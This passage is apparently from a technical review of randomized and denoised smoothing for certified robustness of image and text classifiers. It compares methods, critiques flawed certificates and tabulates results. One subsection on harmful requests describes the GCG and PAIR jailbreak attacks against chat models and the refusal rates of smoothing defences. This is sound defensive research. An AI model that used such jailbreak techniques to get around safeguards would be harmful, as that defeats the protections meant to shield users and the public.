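The function σ(x) is a second smoothed classifier, whose "labels" are the noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Its own noise is fixed and at least as strong as the strongest level it can choose. For each image, the system takes a vote on the noise level and computes R_σ, then takes a vote on the label at that level and computes R_c. Each step is allowed half of the total error probability, so the combined certificate still fails at most once in a thousand. The final radius is the smaller of the two, so if R_σ is 0.6 and R_c is 0.9, it is 0.6. Sun and colleagues also had their proofs checked by computer in the Lean proof language.

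To train the noise chooser, they ran 100 noisy copies of each training image at every noise level and recorded which level gave the largest radius. They gave partial credit to levels that came close, since choosing 0.5 instead of 0.25 may barely reduce the radius for one image and reduce it to zero for another. They then fine-tuned the main classifier on images denoised at the chosen levels. The table gives their ImageNet results with BEiT, using 10,000 noisy copies and noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0.

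| System | Fine-tuned part | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 only | none | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 only | none | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multi-scale | diffusion model | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual | none | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Dual | classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

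With fine-tuning, the dual method beats multi-scale smoothing by three to seven percentage points at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but trails it by eight at 2.0. On CIFAR-10 it leads by about six points at radii 0.5 and 0.75, but its clean accuracy is 71%, compared with 77% for multi-scale smoothing.

Both methods look less impressive when compared with the first row, an unmodified pipeline with σ = 0.5. Up to radius 1.5, that pipeline certifies more photographs than the fine-tuned dual system. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, σ = 0.5 alone certifies 49% of images and the fine-tuned dual system certifies 45%. With 10,000 copies, however, σ = 0.5 cannot certify any radius above 1.6. Varying the noise therefore makes sense for someone who needs large radii on some images and good accuracy on the rest. On ImageNet, multi-scale smoothing is the better of the two methods for this purpose, because it matches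 or beats σ = 1.0 at every radius in the table and adds 19 points of clean accuracy.

On an RTX 4090 graphics card, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds with the dual method, an average of 20.2 seconds with multi-scale smoothing, and 14.1 seconds with a single noise level.

The theorem also allows a different classifier at each noise level. If one classifier does well under weak noise and another does well under strong noise, the noise chooser can send each image to the better one.

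### Guided denoising on a privacy budget

In ordinary denoised smoothing, the denoiser receives only one noisy copy of the image. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave the denoiser repeated access to the submitted image and used differential privacy to limit how much information it received. The group included Lecuyer, who had introduced PixelDP.

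The process starts from pure noise and runs a diffusion model backwards, as if to generate a new picture. At each step, the system moves the model's estimate of the clean image, x̂, towards the submitted image x:

guided estimate = (1 − s)x̂ + s·x

Here s sets the strength of the guidance. The rest of the step is the same as in ordinary image generation, and the fresh noise it adds partly hides what the step has revealed about x.

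If an attacker changes one pixel value by r, the average result of a step shifts by r·s·c, where c is a constant from the diffusion schedule. The effect of this shift depends on its size relative to the fresh noise, which has standard deviation τ, so each step uses up (s·c/τ)² of a budget of 1/σ² for that pixel value. Guidance stops for that value when another step would exceed the budget. A theorem on differential privacy then shows that the whole run reveals no more about x than a single copy of x with noise of standard deviation σ, so the usual radius formula still applies.

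The noise τ can differ between steps and pixels without causing the problem of image-dependent noise, because the model sets τ from the current noisy picture, without access to x itself. For any given noisy picture, the original and the attacked image would get the same τ. The attacker can influence τ only through what earlier steps revealed, which the budget already accounts for.

The printed algorithm starts the budget at 1/σ, while the proof requires 1/σ². This is probably a misprint, but an implementation that followed it would overstate the radius at noise levels above 1.0.

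Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested the method with BEiT on 250 ImageNet photographs, running 20 steps per vote. The table shows certified accuracy at radius 0, which is how often the right label had a certified majority. "Five votes" means five denoising runs for each counted vote.

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot denoising | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
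| Guided denoising, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |
| Guided denoising, one-shot finish | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% |

Guidance doesn't help at σ = 1.0. At higher noise levels it does better than one-shot denoising, but it beats DensePure by only two or three photographs. The one-shot finish is more useful because it comes close to DensePure with a single classification per vote. Few users need noise above σ = 1.0, which already allows radii up to 3.2 with 10,000 copies.

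### Rejecting noisy copies

In *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers*, Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues (2022) observed that a pretrained classifier is often quite uncertain about denoised images, which lowers clean accuracy. They added a trained "rejector" that can discard the classifier's vote on an individual noisy copy. The smoothed classifier still labels the image, using the remaining copies. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy improved considerably without a loss of robustness, especially at medium and high noise levels. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, report that the gains held for both of the 2020 denoisers, DnCNN and MemNet.

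The certificate is valid because Sheikholeslami and colleagues treat "rejected" as one more possible output, so every noisy copy stays in the total. The winning label's share of all copies gives p_A, and any other label's share is at most what remains after subtracting the winning and rejected shares.

Suppose that, at σ = 0.25, the system labels 50% of all copies "cat", rejects 40%, and gives the remaining 10% other labels. No rival can have more than 10%, so the radius is 0.125 × (Φ⁻¹(0.5) − Φ⁻¹(0.1)), or 0.16. The shorter one-rival formula that most software uses would give no radius.

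*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) also builds rejection into the smoothed classifier, and derives two certified radii for it.

### Why the surviving share is not enough

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) proved in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the usual formula can certify a false radius if the rejected copies are dropped from the count. In the example, "cat" has 50 of every 60 surviving votes, or 83%, which would give a radius of 0.24 instead of 0.16.

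In the paper's opening example, a system discards nine out of ten noisy copies, and one label gets 90% of the surviving votes, or 9% of all copies. The smoothing theorem limits how fast the 9% can change as the image moves, because it is the probability that a noisy copy lands in a fixed region. The 90% is a ratio of two probabilities, and an attack can change both, since moving the image also changes how many copies survive. Applying the theorem directly to the 90% would give a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25, but the valid radius is 0.12 if a single rival label gets the rest of the surviving votes, which are 1% of all copies.

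Discarding copies divides every label's count at a given image by the same total, so the same label wins under either way of counting, and only the claimed radius is wrong.

Their counterexample has an "image" with a single value u, noise with σ = 1, and two labels. The classifier's confidence in label 1 rises with u and reaches 90% at u = 1, while its confidence in label 0 reaches 90% at u = −1. The system keeps a noisy copy only if the confidence exceeds 90%, so copies below −1 vote for label 0, copies above 1 vote for label 1, and the rest don't count.

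1. Place the image at −0.1. A noisy copy falls below −1 with probability Φ(−0.9) = 0.184 and above 1 with probability Φ(−1.1) = 0.136.
2. Label 0 wins with 0.184/0.320, or 57.6% of the surviving votes.
3. The shortcut gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576) = 0.19.
4. Move the image to 0.01, a distance of 0.11. More copies now fall above 1 than below −1, and label 1 wins.

The label has changed well inside the claimed radius. Calculating the shares over all copies instead gives ½(Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1. The label changes exactly at zero by symmetry, so the true distance is 0.1.

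Stricter filters make the error worse. If the system kept only copies below −3 or above 3, an image about a third of a unit from the boundary would get 90% of the surviving votes, and the shortcut would give a radius of 1.28. Khilji and colleagues proved that for any share of the surviving votes between one half and one, some filter allows the boundary to be arbitrarily close to the image. Without more information about the filter, that share therefore guarantees no radius.

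Their correction needs no extra runs of the classifier. The system computes a lower bound on the winning label's share of all n noisy copies. It then computes two upper bounds on the strongest rival's share, one from each rival's own count and one from the method of Sheikholeslami and colleagues, and uses the smaller. Each of the three bounds gets a third of the permitted chance of error.

The shortcut is safe when the surviving copies fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The usual formula then holds for the surviving share. A confidence threshold on a neural network does not guarantee a convex region, and in the counterexample the region consists of two separate pieces.

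### False radii in released software

Khilji and colleagues found the shortcut in AuditVotes, a certified defence that Lai and colleagues designed mainly for graph neural networks. Its image version uses a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 with noise at σ = 0.25, and discards every noisy copy that the classifier labels with 90% confidence or less. The released code then divides by the number of remaining copies. The system has no denoiser, but a confidence filter behind a denoiser would have the same problem.

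They recomputed the results for the full CIFAR-10 test set and for CIFAR-10.1, a later set of 2,021 similar images. The table gives the share of images with the right label and a radius above 0.5.

| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving share, as in the released code | 60.1% | 44.1% |
| Valid correction for the same classifier | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| No filter, ordinary certificate | 39.2% | 24.0% |

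On CIFAR-10, nearly half of the reported certificates at this radius therefore lack a proof. A radius without a proof may still be correct, so Khilji and colleagues also searched for actual label changes. They picked 128 images from CIFAR-10.1 without looking at the classifier's output, and 107 of these had a claimed radius above zero. For 12 of those 107, they found a change smaller than the claimed radius that switched the label. One image's label switched from "horse" to "deer" after a change of norm 0.467, although its claimed radius was at least 0.474.

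Tests with 250,000 fresh noisy copies at both ends confirmed each case, and the chance that any of the 12 is wrong is at most one in a thousand. The search could easily have missed other cases, so 12 in 128 is a minimum for this group of images. The findings do not concern the certificate for graphs.

With a valid count, the filter lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 39% to 32% and clean accuracy from 79% to 76%. Khilji and colleagues tried nine confidence thresholds and got the best results with no filter.

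They also built a filter that lets a different formula safely use the surviving share. It keeps a noisy copy only if one weighted sum of its pixel values falls in either of two narrow bands, which limits how widely the surviving noise can spread. On 2,000 images from another CIFAR-10 lookalike, this certified 892 at radius 0.2, compared with 725 for the general correction and 948 for ordinary smoothing without a filter. Sheikholeslami and colleagues reported their improvement with a trained rejector behind a denoiser. The classifier in that setup had never learned to handle noise, so rejection may help more there.

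### Which changes need a new proof

An ordinary denoiser leaves the proof intact because it treats a given noisy image the same way whether or not the original was attacked. The ordinary certificate also requires using the same noise for every image and counting every copy's vote.

| Change to the pipeline | Does the ordinary certificate still hold? |
|---|---|
| Replace or fine-tune the denoiser or the classifier | Yes, after a new count of votes |
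| Denoise or classify each noisy copy several times | Yes |
| Reject uncertain copies but keep them in the total | Yes, with "rejected" as an extra label |
| Discard copies outside a fixed convex region | Yes, even with the surviving share |
| Discard copies by confidence and use the surviving share | No: use each label's share of all copies |
| Fall back on weaker noise when no label has a majority | No: include the rivals' shares at the stronger levels |
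| Choose the noise level by inspecting the image | No: certify the choice too, and take the smaller radius |
| Let the denoiser consult the submitted image | No: limit what each step reveals and add it up |

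## 2023 to 2026: attempts to do without a separate denoiser

The main drawback of denoised smoothing is that it runs a second model on every noisy copy. Since 2023, researchers have tried to avoid this by having a language model clean its own input (self-denoising), by calculating the effect of noise instead of sampling it, and by replacing most of the votes with a quick test. Self-denoising works for text, though its best certificates came from deleting the noise rather than repairing the text. The calculation is fast, but the reported results suggest that its certificates are wrong. The quick test has a sound guarantee, but only on average over many images, and it still needs a denoiser if the classifier wasn't trained on noise.

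### Masked words in place of Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise can be added to pixel values but not to words, and an attack on text is usually measured by how many words it replaces. RanMASK, a 2021 method by Zeng and colleagues, therefore hides random words. It replaces a fixed share of the words with a mask marker, classifies many copies masked this way and takes a vote. Language models often do badly on text full of markers, much as image classifiers do on noisy photographs.

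Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, let the model repair the text first. One vote of their method, SelfDenoise, goes as follows:

1. Replace a random share m of the words with mask markers.
2. If m is below 70%, ask the language model to fill each gap with a suitable word. If it is 70% or more, simply delete the markers.
3. Ask the same model to classify the result.

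The certificate comes from counting. Suppose an attacker replaces r of the L words, and each copy keeps k words. A copy that hides all r replaced words is identical to the same copy of the original text, so the attack cannot affect its vote. The share of copies that keep at least one replaced word is

Δ = 1 − C(L − r, k) / C(L, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The label is safe if p − βΔ > 0.5. Here p is a lower bound on the label's share of the votes, and β is the fraction of the affected copies that voted for that label before the attack.

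In a 20-word sentence with 16 words masked, one replaced word is visible in 20% of copies. With β set to 1, the worst case, the label needs more than 70% of the votes to be certified. Two replaced words raise the threshold to 87%, and three make a certificate impossible. The certificate still holds when the gaps are filled, because the model sees only the masked copy.

Setting β to 1 is always safe, but Zeng and colleagues approximated it by p. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues refer readers to that procedure, so the SelfDenoise certificates probably use the same estimate. It can be too optimistic when the meaning depends on one word. Suppose the right label gets 65% of the votes in the example above, including every vote from copies that show the word "dreadful". The estimate gives 0.65 − 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.52, which is enough to certify the label. But an attacker who replaces "dreadful" could change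 all the votes from those copies, leaving the label with 45%.

### Filling the gaps or deleting them

Both SelfDenoise papers tested Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford model trained to follow instructions, on two datasets. In SST-2, the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In AG News, it sorts short news items into four categories. SAFER, another method in the comparison, replaces words with synonyms instead of masking them. The table shows accuracy on 200 texts per dataset, without an attack and under attack by two programs, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, that could alter up to 10% of the words.

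| Dataset and attack | Alpaca alone | SAFER | RanMASK | SelfDenoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** | | | | |
| No attack | 89% | 85% | 84% | 90% |
| DeepWordBug | 52% | 57% | 52.5% | 64.5% |
| TextBugger | 45% | 54% | 48% | 55.5% |
| **AG News** | | | | |
| No attack | 85% | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| DeepWordBug | 58.5% | 55.5% | 58% | 70% |
| TextBugger | 50.5% | 53% | 53% | 66% |

SelfDenoise gave the best result under every attack, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The improvement on AG News was large, but under TextBugger on SST-2 it beat SAFER by only three texts.

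*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), the follow-up by largely the same group, reports that SelfDenoise's certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News when an attacker may replace 5% of the words. These must be relative gains, because with 100 test texts a difference in percentage points would be a whole number. The SST-2 gain is therefore at most ten texts, and it comes from a single run.

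SelfDenoise did not use the model to fill gaps in these two results. Its best mask rates at that attack size were 70% on SST-2 and 80% on AG News, and at those rates it deletes the mask markers instead. RanMASK used 80% on both datasets and left the markers in. The certified gain therefore came mostly from removing markers that made Alpaca less accurate. Removing them takes no extra call to the model.

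The formula shows why filling could hardly have helped. If an attacker replaces one word, Δ equals 1 − m, so no certificate is possible for any value of β unless the mask rate m exceeds one half. The attack tests in the table used a mask rate of 5%, where the method can resist known attacks but cannot certify even one replaced word. In the certification tests, SelfDenoise filled gaps only at mask rates of 50% or less, and these rates were best only for the smallest attack sizes. On SST-2, those sizes were 1% to 4% of the words, or less than one word in a 20-word sentence.

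### Harmful requests

Ji and colleagues also used the method against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. They ran Vicuna, an open chat model with 13 billion weights, on ten masked and refilled copies of each prompt. A second model judged whether each answer was harmful, and the system returned a random answer from whichever group was larger, harmful or harmless. They report no certificates for this task.

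The test covered 50 harmful requests. The GCG attack appends an optimised string of characters to each request. All of its prompts had succeeded against the unprotected model, and SelfDenoise recognised and refused 100% of them. RanMASK refused at most 88%, and SmoothLLM, which scrambles characters, 86%. The PAIR attack uses another language model to keep rewriting the prompt. When it attacked the defended systems directly, the highest refusal rates were 68% for SelfDenoise, 66% for RanMASK and 56% for SmoothLLM.

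In these rates, an answer such as "I don't understand the question" counts as a failed defence. At the highest noise level, SmoothLLM gave such answers to 76% of the GCG prompts and RanMASK to 14%. If one counts such answers as harmless, all three methods blocked every GCG prompt at that level, and RanMASK did slightly better than SelfDenoise against the direct PAIR attack. Self-denoising therefore has the advantage of letting the model still understand what people ask, which matters more for ordinary users than for stopping attackers.

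*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models (2025)* certifies a defence against harmful prompts, but only for detectors that flag a prompt as harmful. It finds the worst case by solving a knapsack problem, which involves packing the most value into a limited space.

### What self-denoising saves

SelfDenoise needs no training, no access to the model's weights and no second model to store. The owner only writes a prompt with a few examples of filled gaps. This works because a language model outputs text and can be prompted to do different tasks. An image classifier outputs only scores for its labels, so it cannot produce a denoised image.

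Denoising still takes extra computation, however. A certificate used 500 masked copies of the text, so filling the gaps takes 500 extra calls to the model. Each is probably much slower than the classification that follows, because the model has to write out the whole text instead of a one-word label. Ji and colleagues list running time as the method's main limitation.

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) add that nobody checks whether the filled-in words preserve the meaning. They instead draw synonyms from a dictionary and from word similarities, without calling a model. They then group the resulting texts by meaning and count only the votes in the largest group.

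This saves computation but undermines the proof. A synonym depends on the word it replaces, so an attacker who changes a word also affects the copies in which that word is hidden. Yet Wang and colleagues' formula allows for no more change than ordinary masking does, and usually less. They also compute the radius from the share of surviving votes, a shortcut that Khilji and colleagues proved unsafe for Gaussian noise. The same objection applies here because a changed word can alter which copies survive.

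### Calculating the effect of the noise

Lin and colleagues removed both the denoiser and the noisy copies. Their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, estimates from the untouched image how the classifier would respond to noise:

1. Run the classifier once and record its features, the values that enter its last layer. Compute the Jacobian, a table of how fast each feature changes with each pixel value.
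2. Assume that the features change in a straight line as noise moves the pixels. Gaussian noise on the pixels then produces approximately Gaussian scores for the classes. The method also adds some uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
3. Replace this distribution of scores with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. A short formula called the Laplace bridge gives its parameters.
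4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the predicted class has the highest probability.
5. Treat this count as if it came from real votes, compute the Clopper–Pearson bound and insert it into the usual radius formula.

The table compares the method with ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5. The networks are a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer for ImageNet, and the times are for one image on an A100 GPU.

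| Method | Trained on noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| Ordinary sampling | no | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 9.8 s |
| Ordinary sampling | yes | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 s |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | no | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% | 0.7 s |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| Ordinary sampling | no | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 123.5 s |
| Ordinary sampling | yes | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% | 123.5 s |
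| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | no | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.5% | 10.8 s |

The speedup was much larger on small devices, which cannot process many copies at once. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, the time for the small network SqueezeNet fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds, a 494-fold speedup. On a Jetson Orin Nano, which has a graphics processor, the speedups were 28-fold and 33-fold.

Most of the speedup on the A100 comes from using 100,000 copies for the comparison. Ordinary certification with 10,000 copies, as in many papers, would take about 12 seconds on ImageNet, only slightly longer than the 10.8 seconds for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing runs the classifier forward only once, so it probably spends most of its time computing the Jacobian. That computation also requires white-box access, so customers of a commercial service cannot use the method.

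### Why the bound is not a certificate

The Clopper–Pearson bound on p_A, the top label's true vote share, is valid only if the votes come from real noisy copies of the image. In Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the votes come from lists of class probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, so the bound covers only the error from drawing a limited number of lists. Drawing more lists would reduce that error but would not bring the Dirichlet approximation closer to the real votes.

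Lin and colleagues justify the approximation with a theorem about step 3. The theorem bounds the difference between the distribution implied by the Gaussian scores and the Dirichlet distribution, provided the scores vary little and the functions are smooth. They argue that these conditions mostly hold during certification. But the bound contains an unknown constant, holds only to leading order, and is not used to calculate the radius.

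The theorem also omits the straight-line assumption in step 2, which is the larger problem. The derivation requires small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 28, far beyond the radii in the table. The assumption centres the scores for noisy copies on the scores for the clean image, so a network that is confident about the clean image usually looks stable, when in reality it assigns the noisy copies to different classes.

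In its own results table, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certifies 75.2% of CIFAR-10 images with the correct label at a radius of 1.0 and σ = 0.5. That radius requires at least 97.7% of an image's noisy copies to receive the same label. Direct sampling could certify that even a majority received the correct label for only 8.4% of images. If both rows use the same network and test images, as seems likely, the sampled votes contradict the certificates for at least two-thirds of the test set.

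Training on noise provides another check on Laplace-Bridged Smoothing. It raised the accuracy of ordinary sampling from 8.4% to 63.4% but slightly lowered the method's certified accuracy. Lin and colleagues explain that noise training makes the classes less separate and the Dirichlet approximation more cautious, but a valid estimate of p_A should still have risen sharply.

The method computes its label from one pass over the image without noise, so the label will usually match the ordinary classifier's, which small attacks can change. Lin and colleagues did not test the method against attacks. Until someone bounds the error in step 2, the radii are best read as estimates of the network's sensitivity near an image rather than as proven distances.

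### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues kept real noise and a valid proof, but weakened what the proof promises. Their proxy certificate uses the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy to decide whether to approve a label. The owner sets the confidence threshold in advance:

1. Collect 200 to 500 unlabelled images from the same source as the images the system will receive.
2. Run the ordinary certificate on each at the chosen radius. Approving an image that passes can never be a mistake, so only those that fail matter.
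3. Add noise once to each image and record the classifier's confidence in the label.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that would approve only a small share of images that failed in step 2.

In use, the system chooses a label by a vote over 50 noisy copies of the image. It then draws one more noisy copy and accepts the label if the confidence on that copy exceeds the threshold.

An attack could raise the confidence as well as change the label, so step 4 needs a safety margin. The smoothing theorem supplies it. If the owner tolerates false approvals on 5% of inputs, the limit in step 4 is

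Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

At σ = 0.5 this is 1.60% for a radius of 0.25 and 0.41% for a radius of 0.5. An attack within the radius can then raise the average rate to at most 5%. The limit shrinks so fast as the radius grows that the method can't handle large radii, as the ImageNet results show. The right-hand columns use a diffusion denoiser with BEiT and a calibration that takes more compute, with 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image.

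| Radius | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, proxy | Denoiser and BEiT, ordinary | Denoiser and BEiT, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 55.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 51.6% | 42.1% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none | 48.2% | 35.1% |

The proxy also works for text. On AG News, against attacks that insert one token (a word or part of one), it certified 66% of items correctly, compared with 85% for the ordinary certificate. Against three insertions, the proxy certified 24% correctly and the ordinary certificate 60%.

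### What an average guarantee leaves open

An ordinary certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false for any given image. The proxy's 5% limit applies to an average over future images, calibration sets and random noise, so an approval proves nothing about a particular image. The limit is also a share of all inputs, not of approved ones, so if the system approves 29% of images, as the ResNet-50 did at radius 0.5, the guarantee would permit up to 17% of those approvals to be false.

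Measured rates were much lower. When Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 test images, they found false approvals on less than 2% of inputs. But the risk varied by class. At radius 0.12, about 12% of the approved cat and deer images had failed the ordinary certificate, compared with 4% of the approved ship images. The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot choose which images arrive, so it does not cover an attacker who sends only cat images.

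Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for uses that can tolerate occasional errors, such as auditing large datasets. A more cautious user can run the ordinary certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. This recovers the images that the proxy misses, but it saves fewer passes, and the guarantee still holds only on average. With the ResNet-50, this combined method took an average of 829 passes at radius 0.14 and 1,512 at radius 0.5, instead of 2,000.

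### The methods compared

| Method | Preparation | Extra model to store | Work per certificate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing | Train a denoiser, or download a diffusion model | Denoiser | Usually 10,000 to 100,000 passes through both models | For each image |
| SelfDenoise | Write an instruction | None | 500 classifications, plus 500 rewrites if the model fills the gaps | For each text if β = 1, otherwise approximate |
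| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | Estimate the uncertainty of the last layer | None | One forward pass, a Jacobian and 100,000 cheap draws | None proved for the real votes |
| Proxy certificate | Certify 200 to 500 images | Denoiser, unless the classifier trained on noise | 51 passes | On average over images |

Proxy certificates therefore complement a denoiser instead of replacing it. At the speed that Carlini and colleagues reported for their diffusion pipeline, 51 passes take about 2.4 seconds, compared with eight minutes for 10,000. A customer of a commercial service would pay 5 to 8 cents per photograph instead of $10 to $15, but would first have to spend roughly $800 to $1,200 to calibrate on 400 images with 2,000 copies each. The service would have to return a confidence score for the chosen label every time.
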